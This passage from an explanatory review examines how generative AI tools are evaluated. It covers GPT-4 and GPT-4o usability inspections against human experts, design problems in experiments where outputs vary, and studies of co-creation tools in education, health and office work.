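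| | GPT-4 | Five experts combined |
|---|---|---|
| Problems found in the rental app | 73% | 57% |
| Problems found in the language app | 77% | 63% |
| Most severe problems found, both apps | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |
| Problems involving several screens, both apps | 6 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| Reports that weren't real problems, both apps | 95 | 9 |

GPT-4 was better than the experts at spotting small faults in layout. Its performance stayed steady, while the experts found fewer problems in later tasks. But about a third of the faults it reported weren't real problems, compared with 6 per cent for the experts. One concerned the Wi-Fi icon, which belongs to the phone, not the app. The prompt may have encouraged these false reports, because it required at least two problems for each heuristic. The published example of the experts' instructions has no such quota.

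In *Can GPT-4o Evaluate Usability Like Human Experts?*, Guerino, Rodrigues and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on a public website about mining where three experts had earlier found 66 usability problems. From 20 screenshots, GPT-4o found only 21.2 per cent of those problems, along with 27 new ones. About 24 per cent of its reports were false alarms, including guesses about behaviour that a still image cannot show.

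The two teams' results differ partly because they counted problems differently. Zhong and colleagues pooled the problems found by GPT-4, the experts and five research assistants, so problems that only GPT-4 found counted towards its score. The 21.2 per cent figure covers only problems on the experts' list. Adding the 27 new ones makes a list of 93, of which GPT-4o found 41 (44 per cent) and the experts 66 (71 per cent). This narrows the gap, but the experts still found many more.

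Both studies found the models weaker on problems of user control, which is a serious limitation for testing generative tools. A screenshot can't show whether a locked sentence stays locked or whether "regenerate" produces a new idea. Current AI agents can operate software and test these controls directly, so these results from 2024 models probably understate what AI can now do. A model could reasonably make a first pass, with a person removing the false alarms. This would still be an inspection, so designers would also need to find out what users experience.

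### Experiments when every participant sees something different

Controlled comparisons involve users, but they work best when everyone in a group has the same experience. In *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab*, Park, Dillmann and colleagues (2026) examine what went wrong in four of their own studies, run by a team based largely at BMW. Two tested voice assistants in a parked car, with 30 and 21 participants. The other two tested an image tool for designers, first as a paper mock-up with seven people and then as working software.

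In the 21-person study, participants rated the assistant on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire. Follow-up interviews showed that invented answers, delays and unexpected responses often influenced the scores more than the interface did. The researchers had to separate the sessions with invented answers from the others before they could interpret the scores.

Varying outputs can even make the better interface look worse. Suppose a museum compares a plain editor with a new one for revising AI drafts. Four curators use each, and visitors score the labels out of 10. The plain editor helps curators improve every draft by one point, and the new editor by two:

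| | Scores of the AI drafts | Average draft | Average finished label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain editor | 8, 7, 7, 6 | 7 | 8 |
| New editor | 6, 5, 5, 4 | 5 | 7 |

The new editor scores a point lower because its users happened to get worse drafts. Adding participants reduces this problem, but only slowly. Suppose draft quality has a standard deviation of two points and curators' skill adds variation with a standard deviation of one. With 20 people using each editor, the experiment would find the new editor's true one-point advantage statistically significant only about 28 per cent of the time. If each draft goes to one curator in each group, the differences between drafts cancel out, and the figure rises to about 85 per cent.

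When drafts are prepared in advance, curators can't change the request or generate another draft, so the experiment tests only the editing part of co-creation. *To what extent is ChatGPT useful for language teacher lesson plan creation?* (2024) has a similar limitation. Its researchers found that lesson plans from the same prompt received widely varying scores. They ruled out follow-up requests because these would have added even more variation, but a teacher would normally use follow-ups to fix a weak plan.

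Park and colleagues advise researchers to choose between a paper mock-up and a working tool according to the question they want to answer. The mock-up could show whether designers would rather type, sketch or annotate a picture, but only the working tool could show how they responded to a bad image.

The model may also change. In the study of the working image tool, the researchers alternated between two models to keep delays acceptable. They recorded which model made each image, but this added another difference between participants. Researchers can use a dated version of a model, as Guerino and colleagues did, but others can't repeat the study exactly once the company withdraws that version. Even so, some results are stable. Zhong and colleagues repeated their GPT-4 inspection over three months and found about 94 per cent of the same issues each time, mostly worded differently.

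Novelty and habit affect results too. People may rate a tool highly because it is new, or use it less fully because it is unfamiliar. Some designers in the image studies were used to text prompts, so they typed requests they could have sketched. A single session can't show whether this would change with practice.

Park and colleagues make 18 recommendations, of which these seem the most useful:

- Ask participants about their experience with similar tools, and give them a practice task that resembles the real one.
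- Record every prompt, output, delay and failure, and label the failures before analysing the results.
- Ask after each task what the person expected and whether the result matched their intention.
- Prepare substitute outputs in case the system fails.

The recommendations are sensible, but they come from the team's reflections rather than from tests of one method against another. For example, the paper advises against introducing a tool as "AI-powered" because people in the car studies, who hadn't heard their tool described that way, seemed to explore more than the designers did. But these were different people using different tools, and the paper also reports that some car participants fell back on ordinary voice commands.

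Some of the advice can also affect the results. Several designers thought inconsistent images were errors until the researchers explained that the model was exploring different interpretations. Such an explanation could improve ratings by itself, so every group in an experiment needs to hear it. Participants could also skip a task after three failed attempts. If the researchers leave out the skipped tasks, an interface that causes more failures will look better than it is.

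### Education

Studies in education, health and office work use close equivalents of the IBM principles, but often adapt them to the field. In *PedaCo-Gen* (2026), 23 educators evaluated a tool that gives teaching advice while they create and revise instructional videos with AI. They rated it 4.26 out of 5 for efficiency but only 3.78 for how well it reflected their intentions. The tool also did significantly better than a baseline on all 12 principles of a theory of multimedia learning, or how to teach with words and pictures. These principles served as the kind of domain-specific metrics that IBM recommends for evaluating outputs. None of these measures shows whether students learn more from the videos.

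Teachers also choose materials for other people to use. In *Harnessing Generative UI for Education* (2026), 12 US teachers each requested three interactive simulations. They rated the simulations usable, but some wanted them to match learning standards and to give feedback when a student makes a mistake. A designer who considers only the person writing the prompt could easily miss the student's need for feedback.

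When students use AI, steps that slow them down can be part of the lesson. Elkhodr and Gide (2025), in *Embedding Generative AI into Systems Analysis and Design Curriculum*, had 18 student groups plan a supermarket kiosk. The groups wrote their own requirements before seeing ChatGPT's, then accepted, modified or rejected each AI suggestion and gave written reasons.

Elkhodr and Gide report that 84 per cent of groups moved beyond passive acceptance, but the assignment partly guaranteed this by requiring every group to reject at least two of the AI's suggestions. A more informative result is that no group found a gap that both its members and the AI had missed. About 85 per cent of groups considered elderly users and cultural needs when writing requirements, and 90 per cent considered accessibility when evaluating interfaces, but only 10 per cent included it when drawing system diagrams. Elkhodr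 and Gide conclude that students need reminders at every stage. Curators might need them too, but having to justify every accepted sentence in writing would waste their time.

Warnings about uncertainty may also need to change. *How K-12 Teachers Adapt Generative AI to Local Classroom Demands* (2025) describes a case in which ChatGPT couldn't distinguish two Indigenous food traditions. The tool can't link to a source for knowledge that nobody has digitised, so the study proposes flagging such answers and sending teachers to a local expert.

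### Health

In health, even a rare error can injure someone. *Who is Responsible?* (2025) cites a 2023 evaluation of GPT-4 on 450 consultation transcripts, in which the rate of invented content was 1.47 per cent. The evaluators classed 44 per cent of the errors as major, and the errors were concentrated in treatment plans. Newer models may do better, but an average error rate is still of little use for judging safety without information on how serious the errors are.

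Designers in this field often limit co-creation. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), the AI organises data and drafts text, but only a clinician can approve it. A single page shows each section of text beside charts of the supporting data, because the designers found that many tools merely replace writing with checking. If a task critical to the patient's disease is missing, the system marks the case as urgent.

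Physicians in *Between Knowledge and Care* (2025), a study of AI advice on type 2 diabetes, objected to overly directive answers that intruded on clinical decisions without safeguards. They also wanted designers to consider accuracy, safety and clarity together. A clear, confident answer could be a hazard in this setting, even though a designer following the IBM principles might treat it as good communication.

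Some health principles concern the organisation as much as the interface. *The Perceived Influence of AI on the Craftsmanship of Physicians* derives ten principles from group sessions with physicians, hospital staff, policymakers and AI developers in the Netherlands. They include letting professional groups take the lead and making a business case. Note-taking tools also have to fit into existing patient-record software, and *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* identifies this as a constraint on how clinicians review drafts.

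These studies mostly show what people want or find acceptable. *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data* (2026), a study of AI summaries with health professionals, did not assess clinical effectiveness or accuracy. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) tested its patterns in workshops with 14 participants.

Workshops can also favour values that are easy to draw. In *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces* (2026), 14 people used an AI tool to redesign health apps they already knew. They had said that privacy, trust and emotional safety mattered too, but their designs expressed interpretability and accountability more readily. Much of what protects privacy happens off screen, so it is harder to draw than an explanation.

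### Office work

Software teams also write updates, plan projects and train new colleagues. In *What Should I Do?* (2026), Choudhuri, Moussaoui and colleagues turned comments from 860 Microsoft developers into 35 guidelines for using AI at work. A year later, 258 other developers at Microsoft, its subsidiary GitHub and the drug company Pfizer rated the guidelines. Excluding "unsure" answers, they judged a guideline relevant in 91 per cent of ratings and said they wanted to adopt it in 89 per cent.

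The guidelines tell workers how to use AI, whereas IBM's tell designers how to build it. They also set limits, such as not letting AI certify the quality of its own output. The evidence is still similar to evidence from an inspection, because it shows what people endorse but not what they do or whether it helps. Only 8.3 per cent of the Microsoft developers who received the survey responded, and Choudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that people may not follow guidelines they endorse.

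Support was weaker for work that depends on relationships. While 98 per cent of developers wanted AI to ask for clarification instead of guessing, only 62 per cent wanted to adopt the guideline to automate routine communication but require approval for important messages. Some of the rest may have preferred to write their own messages, and some may have wanted fewer approvals. A guideline to limit AI's role in mentoring got 61 per cent support, which suggests that many developers either want AI involved in mentoring or don't mentor anyone.

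Ratings from participants at Pfizer did not differ significantly from those at Microsoft. This is mildly encouraging for applying the guidelines elsewhere, but only 41 people from Pfizer took part, too few to rule out moderate differences. All the participants were software developers, so the study tests whether results carry between companies more than between professions.

### Comparing fields by task

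When deciding whether a result carries over, designers can compare three features of the work rather than its field, such as programming or health. They can ask whether someone can check that an output is correct, how serious an error would be, and whether varied outputs are welcome.

| Field | Can someone check correctness? | Cost of an error | Is variety wanted? | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
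| Programming | Often, by running tests | Low in a trial, high in a live system | Mostly when choosing a design | One translation or five |
| Music | Only technical faults; the rest is taste | Usually low | Usually | Steering tools for novices |
| Writing | Facts, but not style | Low in fiction, higher in public information | In ideas, but not in facts | Plot ideas and shared planning |
| Visual design | Measurements and functions, but not appeal | Low in a sketch, higher in a finished product | Mostly early on | Learning from designers' edits |
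| Education | Facts and standards; learning takes longer | A whole class may learn a mistake | To suit different students | Video-making with teaching advice |
| Health | Often, against records and by experts | Possible injury | In explanations, but not in a safe dose | Drafts that clinicians approve |
| Office work | Figures and dates, but not tone | Low in a draft, higher once someone sends it | In plans, less in routine updates | Guidelines rated by developers |

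Results are more likely to carry over between tasks that share these features. The difficulty of comparing five long code translations is probably a better guide to reviewing five clinical summaries than to choosing between five melodies, because reviewers of code and summaries have to read closely for errors. The benefit of steering a tune towards a mood may carry over to illustration, where people also judge the result by its effect, but it is weak evidence about a tool that recommends medicines.

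Differences within a field can be larger than those between fields. For example, a hospital's hand-washing poster has more in common with a museum poster than with a treatment plan.

The three features don't cover everything. Novices and experts may want different controls, and a hospital's existing software may rule out a design that works well elsewhere. A museum that borrows a feature from programming should still test it with a few curators on real labels, and record how long they take and how many errors they miss.
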